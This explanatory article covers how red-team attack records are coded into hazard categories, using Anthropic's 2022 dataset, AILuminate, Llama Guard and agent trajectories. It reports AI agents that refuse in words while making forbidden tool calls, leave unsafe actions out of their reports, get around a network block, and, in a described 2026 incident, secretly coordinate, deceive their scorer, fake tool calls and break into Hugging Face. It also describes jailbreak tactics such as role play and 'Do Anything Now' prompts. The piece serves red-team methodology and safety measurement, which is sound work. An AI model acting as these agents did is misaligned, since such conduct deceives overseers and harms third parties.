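# Turning raw red-team attacks into new hazard categories

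## Red-team attempts, harms and hazard categories

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled Soviet behaviour, and computer security later adopted it. When the system is an AI model, the attack is usually a conversation. A person types requests to try to elicit a dangerous, illegal or offensive answer, and software records the exchange. A large exercise produces thousands of these exchanges. Before a developer can do much with them, someone has to sort them into hazard categories, and some will fit no existing category.

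Red-teaming is loosely defined. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected that this wording doesn't specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them, or how to report them. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 published works and found instructions ranging from an open invitation to "make the AI behave badly" to briefs on a single risk with its own list of subcategories.

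### Who attacks, and what they leave behind

Some red teamers are crowdworkers, people who take short paid tasks over the internet. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise for which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Other red teamers are specialists. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has brought in outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists examined how well the o1 models could draw up protocols for biological experiments, which few crowdworkers could have judged.

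Members of the public take part too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a late-2024 pilot under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that was open to any adult US resident. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to break the safeguards of three language models. Increasingly, the attacker is itself a language model, which writes prompts, reads the replies and tries again. Of the 228 works in the 2026 review, 190 concern automated methods and 38 concern manual ones, but these counts of publications are weak evidence of how much of each kind of testing companies do in private.

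The choice of attackers affects which failures a red-team exercise finds. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, crowds with limited time tended to stay with topics where bad answers were easy to get, while experts had more time and pursued other risks in more depth. Attack records are therefore a poor guide to the full range of ways a model can fail, because they depend on who took part, how long they had and what instructions they received.

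Each record from the Anthropic exercise contains the full transcript of the conversation between the red teamer and the model. It also includes a short description of the red teamer's goal, which the interface prompted for before the conversation began, and the red teamer's own rating of success from 0 to 4. The other fields are an arbitrary number identifying the red teamer, the model's type and size, and a separate model's estimates of how harmless the text was. A random sample of 1,000 of the 38,961 records also has tags, which are short topic labels that reviewers added afterwards.

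OpenAI's red teamers usually file the conversation together with a category or domain, a level of risk and notes on how they arrived at that level. They therefore do the first sorting themselves when they write up the finding, whereas at Anthropic people who had not taken part in the conversation did it later. Neither arrangement is obviously better, since the red teamer knows what the attack was meant to achieve, while a later reviewer can compare many conversations.

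An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser. It can refuse in writing to delete files and then delete them anyway, so the text alone is not enough to record an attack on an agent. The useful record is the trajectory, which is the full sequence of messages, tool calls, results and changes to the agent's surroundings.

### From attempt to hazard category

An **attempt** is one effort by a red teamer, human or automated, to make an AI system behave harmfully. Papers often call it an "attack". In an invented record, a man tells a general-purpose assistant that he is writing a screenplay, and asks how his hero could read his wife's messages without her noticing. This counts as one attempt whether or not the assistant answers. Analysts use the attempt as the unit they code and count.

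The **sought harm** is the damage that would follow if the attempt succeeded, including who would suffer it. Here a woman would lose control of her private correspondence, and she could also be physically harmed if her husband is violent. Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing every area of testing with a similar question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The **tactic** is the method of getting the answer, in this case a fictional frame. Tactic and harm vary independently. The same screenplay could be used to request a bomb recipe, and a jealous husband could ask his question without a screenplay.

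An analyst who reads the record might label it "secret access to a partner's messages". Social scientists call such a label a **code**. A **codebook** lists the codes, with a definition, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and examples for each. Without one, two analysts can use the same label for different things and not find out for months.

A **cluster** is a group of attempts that an algorithm or a reader has put together because they are similar. The similarity can be of any kind, so an algorithm may well group the screenplay with other screenplays. A **hazard category** is a named class of ways a system can lead to harm, which developers use to organise tests, safeguards and rules. A **taxonomy** is an organised set of these categories, often in levels. The AILuminate benchmark, a standard safety test from the nonprofit association MLCommons, has twelve categories in three groups: physical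 hazards such as violent crimes, nonphysical hazards such as defamation, and contextual hazards, which are harmful only in some products.

Clusters of prompts may not match hazard categories. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, ran a clustering algorithm on prompts that suppliers had written for twelve hazard categories, and it produced thirteen clusters. GPT-4 named the clusters, using "violent crimes" and "intellectual property" twice each. People still have to decide whether a group proposed by an algorithm is a hazard worth naming.

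Following the OECD, Ghosh and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Red-team records are evidence about hazards because they show that somebody thought of a danger and perhaps that the model complied. They do not show how likely the harm is to happen to anyone, because red teamers, unlike most users, are trying to cause trouble.

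A hazard category also differs from a policy rule, which states what a system may do about the danger the category describes. Under "violent crimes", AILuminate lists crimes such as terrorism and kidnapping, then permits answers that describe them and forbids answers that enable, encourage or endorse them. In its contextual group, the rule can vary while the category stays the same. For example, a service for children would forbid sexual content, while a developer whose product offers it as a feature can leave that category out of the test.

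The difference matters in practice once an exercise is over. Ahmad and colleagues write that the task at OpenAI is to work out which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. Where no policy applies, the team must decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour it wants from the model. An organisation can settle these questions about rules without changing its taxonomy. For example, a broad ban on helping with crime may already forbid an answer whose hazard has no category of its own. The model then refuses correctly, as far as anyone knows, but nobody has measured how reliably it does so for that hazard.

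### What hangs on a category

A missing category matters most in measurement. AILuminate has two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one for official grading, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Results include an overall grade and a breakdown by category, so a danger outside the twelve categories has no prompts of its own and no separate result. Annotators mark an answer as unacceptable if it violates any category's definition, whichever category the prompt came from. This helps when a prompt is filed under the wrong category, but not when none of the definitions covers the danger.

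Lists of categories also pass from one project to the next. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. Ten reused existing datasets and usually adopted their definitions of harm too. One participant used a commercial moderation tool to search real conversations, kept the prompts whose answers a second classifier flagged as harmful, and considered the result representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy. This procedure can filter out a danger that the tool's categories don't cover, and the check against the taxonomy may not reveal the omission.

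Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic datasets than about practices inside large laboratories. But the mechanism does not depend on who does the work, because any developer choosing which outputs to block and which bad answers to train against needs a list to choose from.

Categories also reach red teamers through their instructions. Feffer and colleagues simulated this by giving a language model 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions, which varied the risk and how precisely it was named. The model then made 22,500 attacks on five other models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples of harm and less often when they contained explicit definitions of it. They conclude from the whole study that the coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery".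 This is plausible, but the simulation supports only part of it, because the reported effects concern how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm the attacks covered.

Someone may still find a danger by chance when no category exists for it. The transcript is then archived under "Other" or the nearest label that seemed to fit, and the danger tends to go uncounted.

Turning raw attempts into a new hazard category takes several steps. Analysts first define the unit, deciding, for example, whether a conversation that changes subject halfway is one attempt or two. They code the attempts from a codebook, and several people code the same ones independently to check how far they agree. They cluster the attempts by similarity and label each cluster. Then they judge how important each cluster is, since a small one may matter more than a large one, and compare the clusters with what people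 do with AI systems outside the exercise. Next they decide whether a cluster should become a category, join an existing one or remain a note in the file. If they add a category, they revise the codebook and apply the new entry to attempts coded earlier, which is known as back-coding. The order is not strict, and analysts who use grounded theory, a method of social research that builds categories up from the data, expect to repeat the steps.

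### The monitoring example

Suppose, for example, that 100 people have made 2,000 red-team attempts on a general-purpose assistant. The record of each attempt contains a transcript, a stated aim, a success rating and one tag that a reviewer picked from a fixed list. The reviewers tagged 240 attempts, or 12%, as "Other".

In 60 of the 2,000 attempts, the red teamer asks for help secretly monitoring a partner or relative. One wants to track a girlfriend's phone, and another wants to read an adult daughter's email. The reviewers tagged 36 of these 60 as "Other", 14 as "Privacy" and 10 as "Harassment".

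A summary by tag would not show the 60 attempts at all. An analyst who read all 240 attempts tagged "Other" would find 36 of them and miss the remaining 24, which is 40% of the group. Yet each reviewer chose a reasonable tag. A person under secret surveillance does lose privacy, the surveillance may well be part of a campaign of harassment, and a reviewer who thought neither tag quite fit could choose "Other".

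Using a published taxonomy would not remove the difficulty. AILuminate's "privacy" category forbids answers that contain sensitive personal information, such as a home address or log-in details, but instructions for hiding a tracking app on a wife's phone may contain none. Its "nonviolent crimes" category lists psychological abuse and hacking, and would probably cover many of these answers, at least where the monitoring is a crime. But they would be counted together with answers about fraud, arson and the drug trade, so a developer could not tell from the total whether the assistant handles jealous husbands well or badly.

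There are also reasons for caution. The 60 attempts are 3% of the set, and we can't tell from the count whether dozens of people had the idea independently or a few had it repeatedly. A father who checks a six-year-old's tablet is also monitoring a relative, possibly without the child's knowledge, but it is far from clear that he belongs with the others. The 60 attempts may represent one hazard, two hazards, or a gap in the wording of "Privacy" that one more sentence would close.

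## Anthropic's 2022 analysis of 38,961 attacks

Many attacks were also tagged "Other" in real data from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise. Ganguli and colleagues collected the 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022 and released them that August, when the closest comparable public dataset held about 5,000 conversations. They also explained how they sorted the attacks and which kinds they thought were missing.

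### How the exercise worked

Of the 324 crowdworkers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Anthropic instructed them to get an AI assistant to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers suggested a few topics, asked for creativity, discouraged obvious profanity and limited each conversation to one subject. Workers could avoid any subject that upset them.

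After each message, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful answer, and it produced pairs of answers for training a preference model, which scores how harmless a text is. Ganguli and colleagues didn't define "harmful" for the workers because they thought the concept was too complex and subjective. They relied on the workers' own judgment instead.

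The assistant ran on one of four types of model, and workers didn't know which. The plain model had one sample conversation to show it how an assistant talks. The prompted model had fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In the rejection-sampling version, the system generated sixteen answers and showed the worker the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. The fourth type was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to give answers that the preference model scored highly.

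Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so there were twelve versions. The 52-billion-parameter prompted model received 17,739 attempts, or 46% of all attempts, because the researchers needed many on it to train the preference model. Totals for the whole dataset therefore largely reflect how people attacked that one model.

Workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. By the preference model's scores, RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three types showed no such trend. Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, though often because they gave evasive answers.

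### A map and a list of tags

The researchers sorted the attempts in two ways. One covered the whole dataset and used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with texts of similar content getting similar numbers. The embeddings came from the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a transcript, and the researchers averaged the lists from layer 48 over the whole transcript. They then used UMAP, a program that compresses long lists of numbers and is designed to keep similar transcripts close together, to plot each transcript as a point on a flat map. They looked for areas where the attempts shared a theme, drew ellipses around them and named them by hand.

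*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024), a later study of the dataset, lists the resulting cluster names. They include "theft", "identity theft", "piracy" and "making & smuggling drugs". Another, "offensive terms starting with given letter", describes a template that some workers reused, so this cluster reflects the wording of the attacks as much as a harm.

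Ganguli and colleagues expected and found clusters of attempts to obtain discriminatory or offensive remarks. They were more surprised by a small cluster of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation, and by another about animal abuse. The colour of each point showed the worker's success rating, so the map suggested that requests for advice on violence worked more often than requests for offensive language.

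The researchers give a size for only one cluster, the 916 attempts to obtain personal data such as home addresses. Some of the addresses the assistant supplied did not exist. Social security and driving licence numbers were harder to check, so the researchers wrote a search pattern for personal data and removed every matching record from the public release.

For the other analysis, Anthropic's researchers sampled 500 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and 500 on the RLHF model of the same size. Three reviewers read each transcript, rated how successful the attack was, and gave it up to two of 20 topic tags. Their ratings often differed. The tags cover about 3% of the dataset and two of the twelve model versions.

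The researchers drew some of the ideas for the 20 tags from two taxonomies published in 2021: Solaiman and Dennison's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society* and Weidinger and colleagues' *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*. They also consulted technology companies' content-moderation guidelines and read the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data.

Ganguli and colleagues call their analysis "bottom-up", meaning that they collected the attempts first and then worked out what kinds there were. The term describes the map well but the tags less well, because the reviewers chose tags from a list based partly on taxonomies older than most of the attempts. Reading 100 conversations let the data influence the list too, but these were only 0.3% of the dataset, and because they were selected from the most harmful, they were unlikely to reveal subtle dangers.

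The five most common tags were "Discrimination & injustice", "Hate speech & offensive language", "Violence & incitement", "Non-violent unethical behavior" (such as lying and cheating), and "Bullying & harassment". Among these five, the non-violent unethical requests had a relatively high success rate, and the researchers suggest this may be because they were subtler. The rarer tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse. Their rarity is weak evidence about the models, because workers were allowed to avoid subjects they found distressing and some presumably did.

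A sample of 1,000 is also too small for rare harms. If workers had sought a particular harm in 40 of the 38,961 attempts, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them. The map included every attempt, but a reader has to notice a small group on it before counting or naming it.

Reviewers also used "Other" often. Ganguli and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that no fixed list of tags is likely to be complete, but they do not say what the transcripts under "Other" contained. Some may have involved harms missing from the list, and some may have involved no harm at all. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited a related dataset, in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They sorted its red-team prompts into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number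 of clusters. They named one group "Irrelevant", and it included a prompt asking whether time flows only forward.

Chehbouni and colleagues blame part of this on the missing definition of harm. Some workers thought a joke about alphabet soup was harmful enough, while others asked about violent crimes, and the dataset has no label separating trivial requests from grave ones. Anthropic had left "harm" undefined to get more varied attempts. It got them, but later analysts had to work out which ones mattered.

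### What the workers did not try

The models had trained partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to misuse their programming ability, such as requests for software to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The instructions to the red team could have mentioned such attacks, but the researchers kept them general to encourage creativity. They admit that they don't know the right balance between specific and open-ended instructions.

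Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found a method that does not appear in the dataset. They asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, in one case by entering "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for abusive posts, and it produced offensive text. Role play is a tactic, so its absence doesn't point to a missing hazard category, and the reviewers could have tagged the offensive text as hate speech. The absence of malicious code is more serious for a taxonomy because it leaves out a whole class of harm that attackers seek.

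It is less clear whether the dataset lacks copyright problems. The outside experts who tested DALL-E 2 for OpenAI reported problems with copyright and trademarks, a category that Ganguli and colleagues say they did not uncover or consider. But the names on their own map include "piracy", and Harandizadeh and colleagues later found 250 transcripts about pirated films and downloads, which they filed under copyright infringement. The answer depends on whether one category is meant to include both users seeking pirated films and models copying artists' work.

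The workers also may not have been able to judge what they had found. Several asked for bomb-making instructions or a recipe for methamphetamine, and it takes some knowledge of weapons or chemistry to tell whether the answer would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggest asking specialist organisations to test models on such subjects.

Clustering could not have revealed that code attacks were missing, because there were no transcripts of them to cluster. The researchers noticed the gap because they knew what the models had been trained on. They conclude that it may be worth combining a bottom-up exercise with a top-down one, in which red teamers work through a taxonomy of known attack types. Their evidence for keeping the bottom-up exercise is the "Other" tag, which is suggestive at best while its contents are unknown. The missing code attacks are stronger evidence for adding the top-down exercise,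 because instructions that mentioned malicious software would very probably have produced some.

### What others did with the dataset

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues include the dataset in their comparison of four major red-team datasets for language models. Later users of the dataset mostly applied their own categories to it.

Meta used Anthropic's dataset to build Llama Guard, a model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) kept only the first message of each conversation, had one of Meta's models write new answers, and asked an in-house red team to label the results under six categories fixed in advance. The labellers marked 7,228 of the 13,997 prompts in the final set (52%) as "Safe". Some of those may have come from serious attacks, since someone planning to steer a conversation towards something harmful over four turns can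 begin with an innocent question.

"Criminal Planning" was the largest of the six categories, with 3,915 prompts, or 58% of those that were not safe. It was a leftover category, defined to cover only crimes that fitted none of the other five, but this was less obvious than if it had been called "Other" because it was named after a real hazard. None of the six covered privacy. Anthropic's researchers had found hundreds of requests for information such as a stranger's home address. A labeller could put such a request under "Criminal Planning" if they saw a crime in it, and otherwise would probably put it under "Safe".

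Harandizadeh and colleagues reanalyzed all 38,961 transcripts with BERTopic, software that embeds texts, compresses the embeddings, groups them and picks out typical keywords for each group. It produced 38 topics and left 11,365 transcripts (29%) unassigned. They had set the minimum topic size at 150 transcripts, so a rarer harm could not have formed its own topic, however distinct it was. With a different embedding model and grouping method from Anthropic's, the apparent size of the personal data hazard nearly doubled, from 916 transcripts to 1,713.

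The fourth-largest topic, with 2,463 transcripts, matched none of Anthropic's tags or cluster names. Its keywords, such as "help", "robot" and "sorry", look like small talk with a machine rather than a new hazard. Harandizadeh and colleagues assigned the topic to "treat chatbot as a human", a category from the taxonomy of another dataset, Do-Not-Answer.

They then sorted all the topics into that taxonomy's five broad risks and compared the results with the reviewers' tags, which they found on 742 records in the public files. The two agreed closely on malicious uses, on discrimination and hateful content, and on requests for private information. They agreed poorly on misinformation, whose transcripts were scattered among topics about Donald Trump, covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Misinformation is hard to find by clustering partly because false claims about a vaccine and about a president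 share few words, even if an analyst would put them in one category.

NVIDIA's researchers came closest to the combination that Anthropic's researchers had recommended. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) started with twelve categories based on existing taxonomies and added "Other". Annotators who chose "Other" had to explain their choice and either pick from a further set of possible harms or describe the danger in their own words. The NVIDIA researchers later condensed the descriptions into nine more categories, including malware and copyright.

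Only some of NVIDIA's prompts came from Anthropic's published data, so the crowdworkers of 2022 shouldn't be credited with these categories. Others came from a collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which typically tell a model to play a character without rules, much as Anthropic's staff had done. But asking annotators to explain "Other" is an easy precaution and would have shown what Anthropic's reviewers meant by the tag.

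### How models and methods have changed

Feffer and colleagues reused Anthropic's instructions in 2026 as one of the five templates for their simulated red-teaming exercise, but they automated much of the work. Their main attacker was a small language model that wrote prompts in batches of twenty. The prompts failed when sent as written, so an automated procedure had to refine them. The experiment yielded 20,812 usable answers, too many to read by hand. A second language model judged which of them were harmful, whereas in 2022 the person who made each attempt also rated it.

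The simulated attacks succeeded between 16% and 18% of the time, depending on how precisely the instructions named the risk. That is about half the 2022 rate of 35%, but the attackers, targets, judges and scale for judging success were all different, so the drop doesn't show that models have become twice as safe.

The Anthropic records contain no agent trajectories because the assistants of 2022 could only hold conversations. Red teamers now also test agents, and a taxonomy drawn from those records alone would have no category for an agent that deletes a customer's database without permission. Anthropic hosts the dataset but said at its release that it would not update it.

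## Deciding what counts as one attempt

Anthropic's total of 38,961 attacks is a count of conversations. Ganguli and colleagues could have counted messages instead, which would have given a much larger number, or red teamers, which would have given 324. A hazard can look common under one count and rare under another, and some hazards disappear if the unit is too small. Analysts therefore need to choose a unit before coding.

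The usual candidates are below. A turn here means one message from the red teamer together with the system's reply.

| Unit | What an analyst can see | What an analyst can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One message | The wording of a request | Whether the system complied |
| One turn | Which request got a harmful reply | A plan spread over several turns |
| One conversation | The red teamer's aim and how they pursued it | The point where the system gave way |
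| One person's conversations | Repetition, and persistence after refusals | How many other people had the same idea |
| One agent step | A single forbidden action | Harm from steps that look harmless one by one |
| One trajectory | A sequence of actions and its final effect | Help from other agents |
| A group of agents | Coordination and division of labour | Why any one agent acted as it did |

### Turns and whole conversations

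Suppose one of the 60 monitoring attempts in the invented set is a six-turn conversation. A man first asks how to see which apps use a phone's location, and then how to change notification settings. In the third turn he asks how to track his girlfriend's phone without her knowing. In the fourth and fifth he asks about hiding the app and silencing its reminders, and in the sixth he asks whether it will still work if she changes her password.

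This is one attempt if coders count whole conversations, but if they count turns, it is four requests for covert monitoring and two innocent questions. A coder who reads only the first turn marks it as harmless because it looks like a routine support query. Meta's labellers may have done the same with some opening messages for Llama Guard. The last turn alone shows only that somebody is worried about a woman changing her password, so a coder may suspect a stolen account but can't tell that the man is tracking her location.

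The choice also changes the totals. The 60 monitoring attempts are 3% of the 2,000 conversations. If each had six turns, four about monitoring, and the other 1,940 conversations had three turns each, monitoring would account for 240 of 6,180 turns, or nearly 4%. The share would rise only because the monitoring conversations were longer.

Turns are still the better unit for some purposes. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a moderator, a separate model that warns a chatbot of danger during a conversation. They objected that existing datasets often had no labels for individual turns, so their annotators labelled every turn of 2,177 dialogues for attack intent. When the annotators found attack intent in a turn, they also assigned it one or more of 37 harm categories and rated its severity from 0 to 10.

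These annotators knew the attacker's objective from the start. This helps an annotator understand an innocent-looking opening, but it may also lead them to see malice in an ordinary question. An annotator who knew how the monitoring conversation ended could label the first two turns as preparation, while one who didn't know probably wouldn't. Whoever writes the codebook has to decide how much annotators should know.

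Other datasets treat a whole conversation as one attempt. *RICoTA* (2025) has 609 chatbot dialogues that users had posted online. Each dialogue has one label for the type of conversation and another for what the user was testing. The researchers mention cutting the dialogues short as an alternative. But a user's purpose may become clear only late in a dialogue, so whole dialogues suit a study of what users were testing.

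*X-Teaming* (2025) presents automated attackers that plan their approach over several turns, and a safety-training dataset of 30,000 conversations. The conversation is a natural unit here because the researchers were interested in risks that build up over many turns. But they generated the conversations from 10,000 harmful behaviours, an average of about three conversations per behaviour, so the dataset contains fewer than 30,000 different ideas for causing harm.

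A conversation can also be too large to count as one attempt. If the man had gone on to ask for a forged payslip, the transcript would contain two attempts, because he would have sought two different harms. Anthropic tried to prevent this by asking workers to keep to one subject per conversation. Without such an instruction, a workable convention is to count a new attempt when the red teamer seeks a different harm, but not when they reword a request or try another tactic.

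### Turning several scores into one

Analysts who score each turn often also need a single score for the whole conversation. Ganguli and colleagues used their preference model to score how harmless each reply was, given everything before it. This produced one score per turn, which they could summarise by the mean or the minimum (the score of the worst reply).

The two can rank conversations differently, as these invented scores show:

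| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Conversation B | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 | −1.0 |

In conversation A, the assistant gives three harmless replies and then a dangerous one. In conversation B, it is mildly offensive throughout. B is more harmful if we compare the mean harmlessness scores of the replies, but A is more harmful if we compare the minimum scores.

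For most purposes the minimum is the safer choice, because one usable set of instructions can be enough to cause harm. Harmless padding also raises the mean. If the red teamer in conversation A had begun with two more harmless questions, each scoring 2.0, the mean would have risen from 0.5 to 1.0 even though the dangerous reply was the same, while the minimum would have stayed at −3.0. But the minimum is less reliable for longer conversations, because the scoring model has more chances to make a mistake and a single mistaken low score determines the result.

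Ganguli and colleagues chose the minimum as a lower bound on how harmless the assistant had been, and they report that the choice made no significant difference to their results. This supports their comparisons between models, which averaged over many conversations, most of them one to four turns long. The choice could matter more to an analyst reading the 100 worst transcripts in search of new hazards, since the two methods could select different transcripts.

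### Repeated tries at the same goal

Automated red teaming often takes the worst reply out of hundreds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. The rate is usually the share of goals that attackers achieved, such as getting help with a phishing website, not the share of attacks that worked. If software can try each goal many times and needs to succeed only once, the rate rises even though the model is no weaker.

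Researchers re-examined an earlier comparison of two methods of attacking Llama 2, in which one method had scored 89% and the other 31%. The first method had sampled 392 replies for each goal and the second had sampled one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The reported gap therefore doesn't establish which method was better.

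Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, in their plain form, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as a success. They acknowledge that some of the requests were not very harmful, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figure isn't a guide to current models. But for any model whose replies vary, repeating a request raises the chance of getting at least one success.

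Someone building a taxonomy could mistake 392 tries at one goal for 392 pieces of evidence for a hazard. Each try is an attempt, but the record should also identify its goal, so that an analyst can count both attempts and goals.

Human red teamers repeat themselves too. About 50 of Anthropic's workers made some 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues found that these prolific workers had not significantly distorted the comparison between models. But an analyst still has to count the people behind a particular cluster, such as the 60 monitoring attempts, to learn whether many people had the same idea or one person kept repeating it.

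A harm can also be visible only when one person's conversations are read together. A red teamer testing whether a model will help someone secretly track a girlfriend could ask about location settings in one conversation and hiding apps in another, without mentioning her in either. Giving each red teamer a stable, anonymous number lets an analyst link the conversations, but this fails if the person spreads the requests over several accounts.

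### Harm outside the text

An agent's actions may be harmful even when nothing it writes to the user is. Suppose a man asks an agent on a shared laptop to "sort out" his wife's email. The agent opens her settings, creates a rule that forwards her incoming mail to him, and deletes the notice that would have alerted her. It then writes, "Your settings are up to date." A coder who reads only the conversation won't see the forwarding rule and will find nothing wrong.

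An agent can refuse a request in its text while trying to carry it out with a tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, access to mock tools in settings such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm. They treated each interaction of up to ten turns as one unit and scored it twice, once for whether the final text refused the request without revealing personal data, and once for whether the model had tried to make a forbidden tool call.

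All six models sometimes refused in words while attempting the forbidden action. This happened in 219 interactions even when the instructions told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling a tool. Because the tools were mock-ups, the result shows what the models attempted, not that real records would have leaked.

Separate totals for refusals and forbidden calls would have hidden the pattern. If a model refuses in half of its interactions and makes forbidden calls in half, it may have refused the same requests it carried out, or it may have refused half and carried out the other half. Distinguishing these cases requires recording both scores for each interaction.

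Later work found the same split in other settings. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports it in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, when they receive plain harmful requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that, in some cases, behaviour with tools did not match the refusal in chat for as many as 66% of the refused requests.

### Steps, trajectories and spans

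Counting each tool call separately makes forbidden actions easy to find but can miss harm that builds up across calls. An honest user might want to read an email setting, create a rule or delete a notice, so each call can look harmless on its own. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%.

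The choice of unit also greatly affects how dangerous agents appear. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents reacted to ordinary errors such as missing files and blocked web pages. No one was attacking the agents, so these were not red-team attempts, but the counting problem is the same. Of 2,000 trajectories with simulated errors, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. Those trajectories averaged 2.0 such behaviours each, or about 2,600 in total. Counted by step, the harmful share was 6.68%.

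Both percentages are correct and useful. A user who hands over a task wants to know how often the whole task will involve something unsafe, while an engineer designing a filter for tool calls needs the rate per step. Steps are also hard to compare between agent systems because each system logs them in its own format. Jha and colleagues therefore divided each trajectory's length by the usual length for the same system and task before comparing trajectories.

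They also marked whether the agent had planned, attempted or executed each behaviour, and whether it had told the user. Of the medium- and high-severity behaviours that agents carried out successfully, 41% were missing from the final report. One agent found a way around a network block and saved the instructions to a memory that later agents could read. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions.

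Span coding is a compromise between labelling every step and giving the whole trajectory one label. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have language models record a code of two to five words, the span of steps it covers, and a short verbatim quotation as evidence. People can use the same format. For the agent in the email example, a coder could write "covert forwarding of email", note that it covers steps 5 to 7, and quote the tool call that created the rule. A second reader can then check the claim without reading the entire trajectory.

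Spans can also capture failures that have no single location. Lu and colleagues describe agents that announced a change of plan and never carried it out. They argue that labels tied to one part of an agent's work, such as planning, can't capture this failure because it lies between planning and execution. The announcement is harmless by itself, and so is each later step that follows the old plan. The coder therefore has to cite both to show that the agent didn't make the change it announced.

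### When many agents act together

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' records. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which grew out of a shared effort to trick the program that scored their tasks.

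Some records would be puzzling if read alone. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, which could look like a malfunction. The messages show that these agents were gathering information for the others, in some cases because another agent had recruited them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to about 1,300 trajectories, each from one agent. Its investigators relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine included assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. OpenAI first supplied about 285 trajectories found by searching for signs of intrusion, a search that could easily miss an agent that helped the group without attacking anything itself. It later supplied 1,196 found by searching for use of the main message board.

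Most of the trajectories lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% contained tool calls that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer, so a verbatim quotation from a trajectory does not always prove what the agent did. The investigators also delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose errors went unnoticed for some time. These problems make the details less certain, but they cast little doubt on the coordination itself, because it left tens of thousands of messages.

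The unusual part of this incident is that agents meant to be separate pooled their work and divided it up. To record that hazard, an analyst has to code the group as one unit and link it to the trajectories of its members. Coding each trajectory separately could produce an accurate count of some 700 cases of hacking, a hazard that existing taxonomies already cover, but it would omit the coordination between agents.

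### A rule for choosing the unit

The best general rule is to store the smallest unit available, assign hazard codes at the level where the harm is complete, and report the unit with every count. Analysts can always combine turns into conversations or steps into trajectories, but they can't recover the turns from a file that has only one label per conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct errors in success rates afterwards unless they logged their data "at a very granular level".

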